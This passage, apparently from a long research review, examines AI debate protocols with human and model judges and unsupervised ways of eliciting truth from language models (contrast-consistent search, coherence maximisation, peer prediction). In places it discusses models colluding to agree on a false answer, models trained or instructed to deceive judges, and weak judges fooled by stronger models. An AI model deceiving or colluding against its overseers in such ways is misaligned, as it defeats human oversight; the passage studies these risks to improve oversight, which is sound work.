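| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Models may concede | 62.1% |

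Exactly one model was right on each question, so picking one of the two answers at random would have been right 50% of the time. On average, the debates did no better. Letting the models concede improved accuracy, but the judge contributed very little. When the models agreed, the judge adopted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have given an accuracy of about 65%, slightly more than the protocol achieved. A judge would need to know which model was better, but could learn that from the models' track records.

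Results also varied with the models. When GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking could concede, judges were 21.3 points more accurate than after a debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only 4.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, this second pair often agreed on the wrong answer, sometimes because the model with the right answer had given it up, much as people sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Judges were right only about 38% of the time, compared with 57% after reading two independent arguments.

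Jiang and colleagues' concession protocol assumes that the models are generally honest. If both wanted to mislead the judge, they could agree on a false answer, and the judge would almost certainly accept it. Debate is meant to avoid this by giving each model a reason to expose the other. The advantage of concession also disappeared with stronger judges, who did about 3 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues didn't train models with their protocol, so nobody knows whether the models would keep conceding honestly if their reward depended on the judge's approval.

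### How far the results carry over to fuzzy tasks

Developers need model judges most on fuzzy tasks. Even programming is partly fuzzy because, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton note, code should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests. Elasky and colleagues regard the benefits of debate on fuzzy tasks as a hypothesis, and Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether debate helps on them.

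A critic can sometimes help a judge by turning a vague judgement into a specific one. A judge may not know whether a research proposal is good but may understand the objection that the treated patients were younger than the others. The judge can check this against the proposal, much as it can confirm that a particular input makes a program fail. This should work best when a flaw is hard to find but easy to recognise once someone points it out.

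On fuzzy tasks, the judge often can't test a critic's objection, such as the claim that a conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on such tasks. Even in mathematics, they had trouble teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions well when it trained on known answers, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

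Developers would also lose the measurements that made these experiments possible. They could still notice a critic that wins every debate or a proposer that impersonates the judge. But they couldn't confirm that a word limit had kept accuracy high, or that the critic was better than the judge at recognising good answers. If the limit kept the critic from explaining subtle flaws, the proposer's answers might get worse without anyone noticing.

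Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on fuzzy tasks by training a small model with a small judge and having a more powerful model, which takes no part in the training, assess the results. This could reveal tricks that fool only the small judge. But if the powerful model shares the small judge's blind spots, it will approve the same bad answers. Experts could check its assessments on a sample of the tasks, if they can judge the work reliably themselves.

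## Experiments with debate before people who already hold a view

Most judges in those experiments had no opinion about the answer until the debate began. People who judge a claim about vaccines or masks usually already have an opinion, and may accept a weak argument because it supports their view. Rahman and colleagues, whose study supplied the mask example, therefore chose judges based on their opinions.

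### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and recruited 68 of them as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19. The other half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence, then answered again after a session of about 11 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each session lasted three rounds and was either a debate, in which the judge could question both sides, or a consultancy, in which one AI argued for a randomly assigned answer. The researchers gave the models web pages to cite, including misinformation that supported the false side, but judges saw only what the models told them.

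Over 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancy sessions, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published figures also imply how often judges changed their minds in each direction:

| Judges | Protocol | Accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 13% | 43% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% → 56.0% | 36% | 42% |
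| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% → 69.0% | 17% | 46% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% → 64.3% | 25% | 49% |

Debate and consultancy corrected wrong answers at about the same rate. Debate did better because it caused fewer harmful reversals, especially among mainstream judges, where it led consultancy by 15.2 points. Its 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. One chart caption in the paper describes that lead as significant, but the text gives p = 0.2, which fits the sample sizes. The difference between the two leads could also be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the results don't establish that debate works for one group and not the other.

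Judges were better calibrated after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 after a consultancy. Only the debate score is better than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 50%.

All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised than the consultancy judges, and probably better at weighing arguments. Similar starting accuracy in the two protocols doesn't rule this out, because it measures what judges knew before they heard any arguments.

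### What a wrong adviser does to the comparison

A judge in a consultancy may hear only the false side, while a debate always includes the true one. When the adviser argued against judges who had started out right, their accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, and to 39.5% among mainstream judges. When it argued against judges who had started out wrong, 74.7% switched to the right answer, a truth advantage of 24 points over the 50.7% who had switched away from it. Overall, the accuracy of judges whom the adviser contradicted still fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, because most of them had started out right.

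Pooling the sessions by whether the adviser was right gives a final accuracy of about 84% with a right adviser and 37% with a wrong one. Debate, at 70%, falls between them. If an adviser is right with probability $q$, the judges' expected accuracy is roughly

$$0.84\,q+0.37\,(1-q)$$

This reaches 70% when $q$ is about 0.7. Judges would therefore do better with debate than with an adviser that is right 60% of the time, but worse than with one that is right 90% of the time, which would bring them to about 79%. The estimate assumes that judges would treat a better adviser the same way as this one. If they knew the better adviser's record, they might trust it more and score higher.

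One argument for the comparison is that nobody knows how often a model is right on questions that people can't check. An adviser who argues for a random side stands in for a model that may be misleading its judge. With debate, the judge scores 14 points lower than with an adviser who is right, but 33 points higher than with one who is wrong. Whether debate helps overall therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong, which the experiment fixed at about half.

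### Little-known science

People may be easier to correct when they have weaker opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that most of them knew little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They analysed answers from 507 people, each of whom judged one question.

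Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used these choices to balance the groups, so that about half the participants began with the wrong general belief. Participants then chose between a more specific pair of statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning a single adviser, they chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser, with at most 100 words per turn.

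Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 gave up a right one. Yet average confidence rose more with the adviser (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than with the debate (from 58 to 68).

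The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028) after correction for the number of tests. The evidence that debate beat the adviser is weaker, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower, below chance, and so had more room to improve. The groups also finished only nine points apart, a difference that random variation could easily produce with so few people.

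Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They had been right 50.6% of the time on the first question and were right 58.4% of the time on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because this group scored about as well as the people who answered the original question again. But the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carries over.

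The answer key also has weaknesses. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no specialist checked them. In a question about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the statement marked true was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The statement marked false was that the government paid for exploratory research and later dropped it as not viable. But the government had funded a supersonic airliner at Boeing until Congress cut the funding in 1971, so a judge who knew this history might well have chosen the "false" statement.

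People would have done far better by asking any of five leading models directly and accepting its answer. Without a debate, these models chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people after a debate. Debate is meant for cases where a model may not honestly report what it knows, but these questions gave people little reason to distrust the model.

### Voting and talking it over

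In theory, jurors with different blind spots should make fewer mistakes together than alone. Carro and colleagues tested this partly by reusing answers they had already collected. They formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it.

Weighting the votes by confidence did slightly better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a weighted vote, each judge's confidence counts towards the statement that judge chose. If two judges choose the false statement with confidence 40 and 30, and the third chooses the true one with confidence 80, the true statement wins by 80 to 70. This helps only if confident judges are right more often, as they were here. Among people who had read debates, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 75% for the roughly one in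 four who were at least 85% confident.

Most of the gain of nearly 20 points probably came from the debate rather than the voting. In one of the experiments that supplied the answers, 127 people judging alone were right 63% of the time after reading a debate. After the debate, weighted voting beat simple majority voting by only two groups out of 72, the same lead it had before. Weighted votes after the debate were right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, and 44.4% of the time in the others.

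Discussion added even less. Those 127 people then discussed the question in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the question with two models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. A developer who can pay three judges would probably do better to collect their votes separately than to pay for a discussion.

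### When models are the judges

Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

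Much of the trouble with small models came from the order of the arguments. When the researchers told Gemma to hold the correct general belief, it was right 94.8% of the time if the true side came first and 29.3% if the true side came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. A developer can easily detect an order effect by showing the judge every debate twice, once in each order.

Because the models already knew most of the answers, the researchers also tried instructing them to hold a mistaken view. Before the debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed its false belief so closely that it was right only 3.5% of the time, and debate raised that to 20.2%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret as evidence about persuasion, because the instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the arguments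 were strong enough. A model that didn't change its mind may have been following the first part of the instructions.

Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results when they gave GPT-4o personas based on each human judge's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. After a debate, the models with personas were correct up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But they imitated people poorly. After a debate, a model with a person's persona agreed with that person's verdict 66% of the time, compared with 68% for a model without one. A developer could use such models as judges, but not to find out how sceptical people would react to a debate.

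Adding more model judges did not reliably improve accuracy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, largely because judges in the minority gave in, whether or not they were right. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed several models and personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports using varied juries, although the experiment did not separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

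### Swaying a judge by presentation

Even judges who start with no view can form one because of how an argument is presented. Liu and colleagues studied debates about detective stories. Their main hypothesis, which they preregistered (recorded publicly before collecting the data), was that judges would lean towards whichever side used a rhetorical trick.

For each of four stories, a model wrote a plain debate in which both sides recounted the facts, accused a suspect and rebutted each other. The researchers then had the model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

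- Anchoring: the speaker picked one fact from the opening and measured all later evidence against it.
- Jargon: the speaker described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- Fallacies: the speaker relied on a faulty form of argument, such as pretending that only two explanations were possible.
- Verbosity: the speaker added another reason, with supporting facts and an explanation.

They applied each trick to the side accusing the culprit and to the side accusing an innocent suspect, and made two versions of each. With the four plain debates, this gave 68 debates. Judges read only the debate, not the story.

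Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side used a trick, and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. The researchers reported half of this gap, a shift of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. With only about 75 judges for each trick, none of these estimates was statistically significant on its own, and there was no evidence that any trick worked better than another.

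The longer speeches contained an extra relevant reason, so it wasn't necessarily irrational for judges to find them more convincing. In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker used a trick. The tricks therefore seem to have helped mainly the second speaker, by cancelling the advantage of going first. This comparison is rough because only 72 people judged plain debates.

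Few judges noticed the manipulation. About 55% reported some bias in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the plain ones. In the manipulated debates, 30% correctly named the side using the trick and 11% named the kind of trick. Familiarity with a particular bias did not protect judges from it. Judges who named the right side were less inclined to follow it, but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% versus 51%). The side using the trick was right half the time, so distrusting it led judges to the wrong answer about as often as the right one.

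Judges also found the culprit only about half the time in the plain debates, so the tricks don't explain why so many verdicts were wrong. For the rival suspect, the researchers had chosen the innocent character whom readers of the original story most suspected, which made the cases hard. Still, both sides had the same evidence, and the side defending the truth had no visible advantage.

### Disputed facts and open questions

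None of these experiments fully tests a judge who is committed to a wrong answer. The detective stories were new to their judges, and people had only weak opinions about the little-known science. Even the COVID-19 sceptics started out nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general opinions barely affected their judgments of the specific claims. The closest evidence comes from judges in the COVID-19 study who were wrong but at least 70% confident. Debate corrected a third of them, while a single adviser corrected 42%, a difference that could be due to chance.

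All three experiments also score verdicts against an answer the researchers accept, so they test disputed facts rather than contested questions such as whether wealth should be taxed. A debate might change people's minds about a contested question, but without an accepted answer, the change wouldn't show that their judgement had improved. Carro and colleagues deliberately left out such questions and suggest that studying them would need other measures, such as bias and fairness.

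Part of the method for such a study already exists in the main test by Liu and colleagues. It compared verdicts on the same case when one side used a trick and when the other did, so it didn't depend on who the culprit was. Researchers could do this with the wealth tax by swapping the order of the speakers, the length of their speeches, or the models that argue each side. If 60% of judges favour the tax when its advocate speaks first and 45% when its opponent does, the order has moved the result by 15 points. Researchers can see that this is a fault without knowing whether the tax is fair.

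Researchers could also score the factual parts separately. Before and after the debate, judges might estimate how much money a specified tax would raise, or say which revenue estimates economists dispute. The debate would count as a success if a judge who still opposed the tax came out better informed about revenue, or if a supporter could now state the case against the tax in terms its opponents accept. Researchers could question the judges again some weeks later, after they had heard the best replies to both sides, to see whether their verdicts outlasted the impression the debaters made.

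The share of people who change their minds would be a poor measure of a debate's success. A debate hasn't failed if two people understand the facts and each other's reasons but still disagree about fairness. A debate may also bring everyone to the same verdict by leaving out a consideration that some of them would have found decisive. To detect that, researchers would have to ask people on each side whether the debaters had properly made the case for that side, as well as which debater won.

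## Measuring truth without a judge who knows it

Debate still needs a judge to decide who is right, but some methods do not. Developers can train a model only on questions people can answer, look for signs of truth inside the model, or score an answer by how well it predicts other models' answers. Each method relies on a pattern that usually goes with truth, so it fails when something else produces the same pattern.

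Most of the examples come from two datasets, GSM8K and Political Ideologies. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. In one, Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. He keeps ten pencils and gives the rest to five friends, who get eight each, so each box held five. The model's task is to classify a proposed solution as correct or incorrect. Political Ideologies contains typically liberal or conservative claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. No answer key can settle a claim like that, so a good method should not classify it as true or false with high confidence.

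### Training on questions people can answer

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy to people supervising a more capable model. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label a set of questions, mistakes included, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. They measured the share of the gap between the two models that GPT-4 recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

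The ceiling is GPT-4's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on standard language tasks, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded confident predictions. It could outperform its supervisor because it already had many of the abilities the tasks required, and the labels mainly had to bring out the relevant ones. The results were much worse when the student was a reward model.

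Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why real oversight may be harder. First, GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned how a GPT-2-level model goes wrong, but a future model will have learned a great deal about human mistakes and could easily come to repeat them. Second, GPT-4's pretraining data included many human answers to such questions, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out.

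Easy-to-hard generalisation avoids wrong labels by using only questions that people can label correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions, such as third-grade science, and tested them on harder ones. They compared the result with training on hard questions and with no training:

$$\frac{\text{easy}-\text{untrained}}{\text{hard}-\text{untrained}}$$

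All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. Training on easy questions usually achieved 70% to 100% of the gain from training on hard ones. It could do better than hard training when the hard labels contained more errors. Such errors are a realistic worry, since people who have or are studying for PhDs get up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. But the measure is a ratio, so a high percentage can represent a small gain. If hard training adds only four percentage points of accuracy, 75% of that gain is three points.

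Hase and colleagues also saw signs that the benefit shrinks when the gap in difficulty is large. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found clearer evidence of this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of thousands of models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, divided each dataset into tenths, and trained models on one tenth at a time. The models improved mainly on questions of similar difficulty. When the gap was wide, training sometimes made them worse.

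These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how hard they are for models, which had little to do with how hard they are for people. Oversight becomes difficult when people can't label a question, even if it is easy for the model. Training on easy questions might be enough to elicit the model's knowledge in that case, but if the question is also hard for the model, it may not have the knowledge to answer.

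The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues had models imitate sample answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy planning problems improved performance on harder ones with every method tested except plain imitation. Reinforcement learning worked best. But the harder problems were more complex versions of the same task. When the researchers presented the same procedures in a different form, training helped very little or made performance worse. A physics derivation that needs an unfamiliar method may be more like a change of form than a more complex version of the same task.

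### Looking for truth inside the model

Unsupervised elicitation uses no answers already known to be correct. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. CCS writes each question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", so the two versions cannot both be true.

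Before comparing the two versions, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the clearest difference between them would be the last word. It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the versions opposite values. A small formula called a probe turns each text's position along that direction into a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training makes this quantity small, on average over the questions:

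$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give $0.01+0.04=0.05$, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The formula does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so someone has to decide that separately.

The main objection is that other properties besides truth also reverse when a claim is negated. Suppose the question about the pencils mentions that a professor thinks there were four in each box. The professor then agrees with only one of the two answers, just as only one is correct. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS formula, and found that such probes pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the model, even if it has nothing to do with knowledge.

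In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this with internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that are consistent and that a model can predict from one another. A model that sees many solutions labelled "true" or "false" according to whether the mathematics is right can work out the rule and predict the next label, but it can't do so if the labels are random.

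ICM gives a set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})-I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, and $P$ is the probability the model gives that label after seeing the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling both "five pencils" and "four pencils" true. Without $I(D)$, the model could label every example true, which would make each label perfectly predictable from the others.

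The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and changes other labels if they now contradict it. It keeps the result if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the result with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time, so the search can recover from early mistakes. The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50. At that weight, the score drops by about 20 points if one label's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but by only two points for a contradictory pair. Predictability therefore affects the score much more than contradictions do, which is one reason the algorithm repairs contradictions directly.

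The researchers then trained models on the labels ICM had found. This table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on other labels, and with the best CCS probes:

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| More helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
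| Which of two bloggers is male | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

The reference labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they are individual people's choices. The blog task is the closest to real oversight, because people were right only about 60% of the time and the model could do much better. ICM elicited nearly all of that ability without anyone giving the model an answer.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model assigned those scores, so they don't directly measure what people would think of the answers.

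One test was designed for ICM to fail. It used pairs of poems labeled to match the taste of an imagined person who loves poems about the sun, so the better poem was always the one that contained the word "sun". The model was told only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with this person's taste. Coherence can't recover a preference that nobody has told the model about. A model could likewise label claims about a wealth tax very coherently, but according to a view of fairness that the person asking doesn't share.

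*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the link between coherence and accuracy as a preference for simple explanations. Many sets of answers could fit the limited evidence from training. Choosing the set that the pretrained model rates as jointly most likely works well if that model is a good summary of the world its text came from. The argument depends on the text, since a model trained only on physics written before 1880 would probably rate "light travels through the aether" as highly coherent with the rest of that text.

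### Scoring answers by what they predict

Peer prediction began as a way to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, which they call the expert although it may be very weak, tries to predict one participant's answer (the target's) before and after reading another's (the source's). The source's score is

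$$\log P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log P(\text{target's answer})$$

Suppose the target's answer is that each box held five pencils. The expert first gives this answer a probability of 0.4, then 0.6 after reading the source's working, so the source scores $\ln 0.6-\ln 0.4\approx 0.41$. If a misleading solution had lowered the probability to 0.2, the score would have been −0.69. A solution that leaves the probability unchanged scores zero. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and the scores are averaged.

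The expert never decides who is right. The method assumes that informed answers are more useful for prediction than uninformed ones. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes other people will make, but someone who fell for the trick is less able to predict the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues build on an existing theorem that honesty is an equilibrium. If everyone else answers honestly, no participant can expect a higher score by lying. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score, but some can tie with honesty. For example, if every participant swapped "true" and "false", and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well. The theorem assumes that all the models share a prior, meaning the same beliefs about how the participants' answers tend to go together.

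Models trained on different text won't share a prior, so the researchers proved a second theorem for models that differ. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, drawn from the same varied population. The number needed depends on the ratio $R=(I_0+L_0)/\epsilon$. Here $I_0$ and $L_0$ limit how strongly answers can depend on one another and how far the priors can differ, and $\epsilon$ is the most a liar could gain. There must be at least

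$$16R\,\log\left(R+|A|/\delta\right)$$

of each, where $|A|$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $I_0+L_0=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and four possible answers, this comes to about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Such bounds are often far larger than necessary, but the experiments used only a handful of models, so their success rests on evidence and not on this theorem.

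In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to favour the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters, about 60 times smaller than Llama. Using a model with 7 billion parameters as an ordinary judge worked less well. Peer prediction made little difference to models that hadn't first learned to deceive, so the experiment is better evidence that it can repair dishonesty than that it can improve an honest model.

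Another experiment tested whether the scores could distinguish honest copies of a model from copies instructed to deceive. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked with size gaps of more than 100 times, and worked better as the gap grew. A misleading answer from the source harms a weak expert's prediction more because a weak expert has to rely on the source, while a capable one can often predict the target's answer by itself. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval, without any instruction to lie.

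The method therefore depends on the expert being weak, and choosing the wrong expert can reverse the result. When participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, scores from an expert with 0.5 billion had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was correct. With an expert of 7 billion, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, which works only if those questions resemble the hard ones.

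How closely scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 for mathematics and biology and 0.75 for physics, but only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models differ more in their priors outside the sciences. On claims about personal liberty or fair taxation, two models with the same politics would predict each other's answers well and could earn high scores even if neither had any special knowledge of the truth.

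### Harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that researchers had tested easy-to-hard training and unsupervised elicitation on datasets that were too convenient. In those datasets, truth was usually the most noticeable difference between the examples, about half the examples were true, and every question had an answer. They removed each of these features in turn.

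For the first test, they showed Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem and asked which was better. They added a sentence saying that a professor had reached one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because a professor's opinion stands out more to the model than grammar does.

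They had similar trouble with claims by politicians and other public figures. Every method mostly picked out political leaning when the prompt was about whether a claim was left-wing, as it should, but nearly every method still did so when the prompt was about whether the claim was factually correct. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed fixing this sort of distraction by grouping similar activations and subtracting each group's average separately. Canavan and colleagues found that this didn't appreciably help with the professor's opinion.

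In the second test, they varied the proportion of true examples. A developer looking for malicious code, for instance, will mostly have harmless code to learn from. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so when CCS subtracts the averages, it removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS did get significantly worse when every GSM8K solution was correct. By the same argument, CCS should also have failed when every solution was incorrect, but it did as well as usual or better, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

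On sequences of computer commands, where 99% or all of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained on easy statements of the form "61 is larger than 52" did well at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. It never used the unbalanced examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time. With the 8B model, it did so 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This easy-to-hard transfer therefore apparently depends on the model.

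The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with the political claims. A good method should give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to claims about gun rights. The researchers measured this with relative confidence, the share of the overall variation in scores that comes from variation within the mathematics:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\text{Var}(\text{mathematics})}{\text{Var}(\text{equal mix of both})}$$

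Suppose a method scores solutions at +2 or −2 and political claims at +1 or −1. The variances are 4 and 1. An equal mix has a variance of 2.5, of which the solutions contribute 2, so relative confidence is $2/2.5=80\%$. If the political scores were also +2 or −2, relative confidence would be 50%.

Some methods were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. Repeated prompting, in which the model labels examples and then learns from its own labels, separated the solutions well but gave equally confident answers on political claims. CCS failed because it gave mathematical and political text different average scores, as if its task were to tell the subjects apart. A probe trained with correct labels for the solutions and a target of 0.5 for the political claims did much better. The model's activations therefore contained enough information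 to treat solutions and political claims differently, but the unsupervised methods didn't extract it.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and mixing CCS with easy-to-hard training, but these helped only sometimes. The tests may overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's direction meant "true". However, they didn't test ICM, only repeated prompting, which takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and some of their mixtures were artificial.

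They left out peer prediction, but its formula suggests how it would perform. If 99% of commands are safe and every participant always answers "safe", their answers give the expert no information and score zero, so unbalanced data should be less of a problem. A professor's opinion could be a serious problem, because if several participants repeat it, each one's answer makes the others' easier to predict, which the formula rewards.

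### What disagreement proves

When two models disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two models mark 100 GSM8K solutions as correct or incorrect and disagree on 20. Exactly one model is wrong each time. If they make $e_1$ and $e_2$ errors in total, disagree on $d$ questions and are both wrong on $s$, then

$$e_1+e_2=d+2s$$

We can tell without an answer key that the two models made at least 20 errors between them, so at least one has an error rate of 10% or more. But we can't work out $s$ from the marks. The total could be 20 errors or 80, and if the models had agreed on everything, both could have been right every time or wrong every time.

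Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to build an alarm. A developer sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let both judges meet it. The alarm needs only the number of times each judge gave each verdict. In his example, two judges compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One judge preferred answer A 5 times and answer B 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other, GPT-4, preferred A 4 times and B 18 times, and called 3 ties.

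A judge can't correctly identify more verdicts of any kind (A, B or tie) than it called. Taking the smaller of the two judges' counts for each kind gives $4+10+3=17$, so the judges can't both be right more than $17/25=68\%$ of the time on every kind. Corrada-Emmanuel gives a stricter limit of 46%, but this appears to be a mistake, because if the true verdicts were 6 for A, 15 for B and 4 ties, both judges could be right at least two-thirds of the time on each kind.

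The alarm shows that something is wrong but not which judge is at fault. It also depends on the assumption that a correct answer exists. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that human experts agreed on only about 80% of such comparisons, and logic alone can't determine whether they made mistakes or the question had no single right answer. The same reasoning applied to gun rights would lead to the conclusion that a liberal or a conservative had made an error, only because someone had decided to mark the claims true or false. A developer might do better to measure how opinion is distributed, which requires different methods.

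### When models share a mistake

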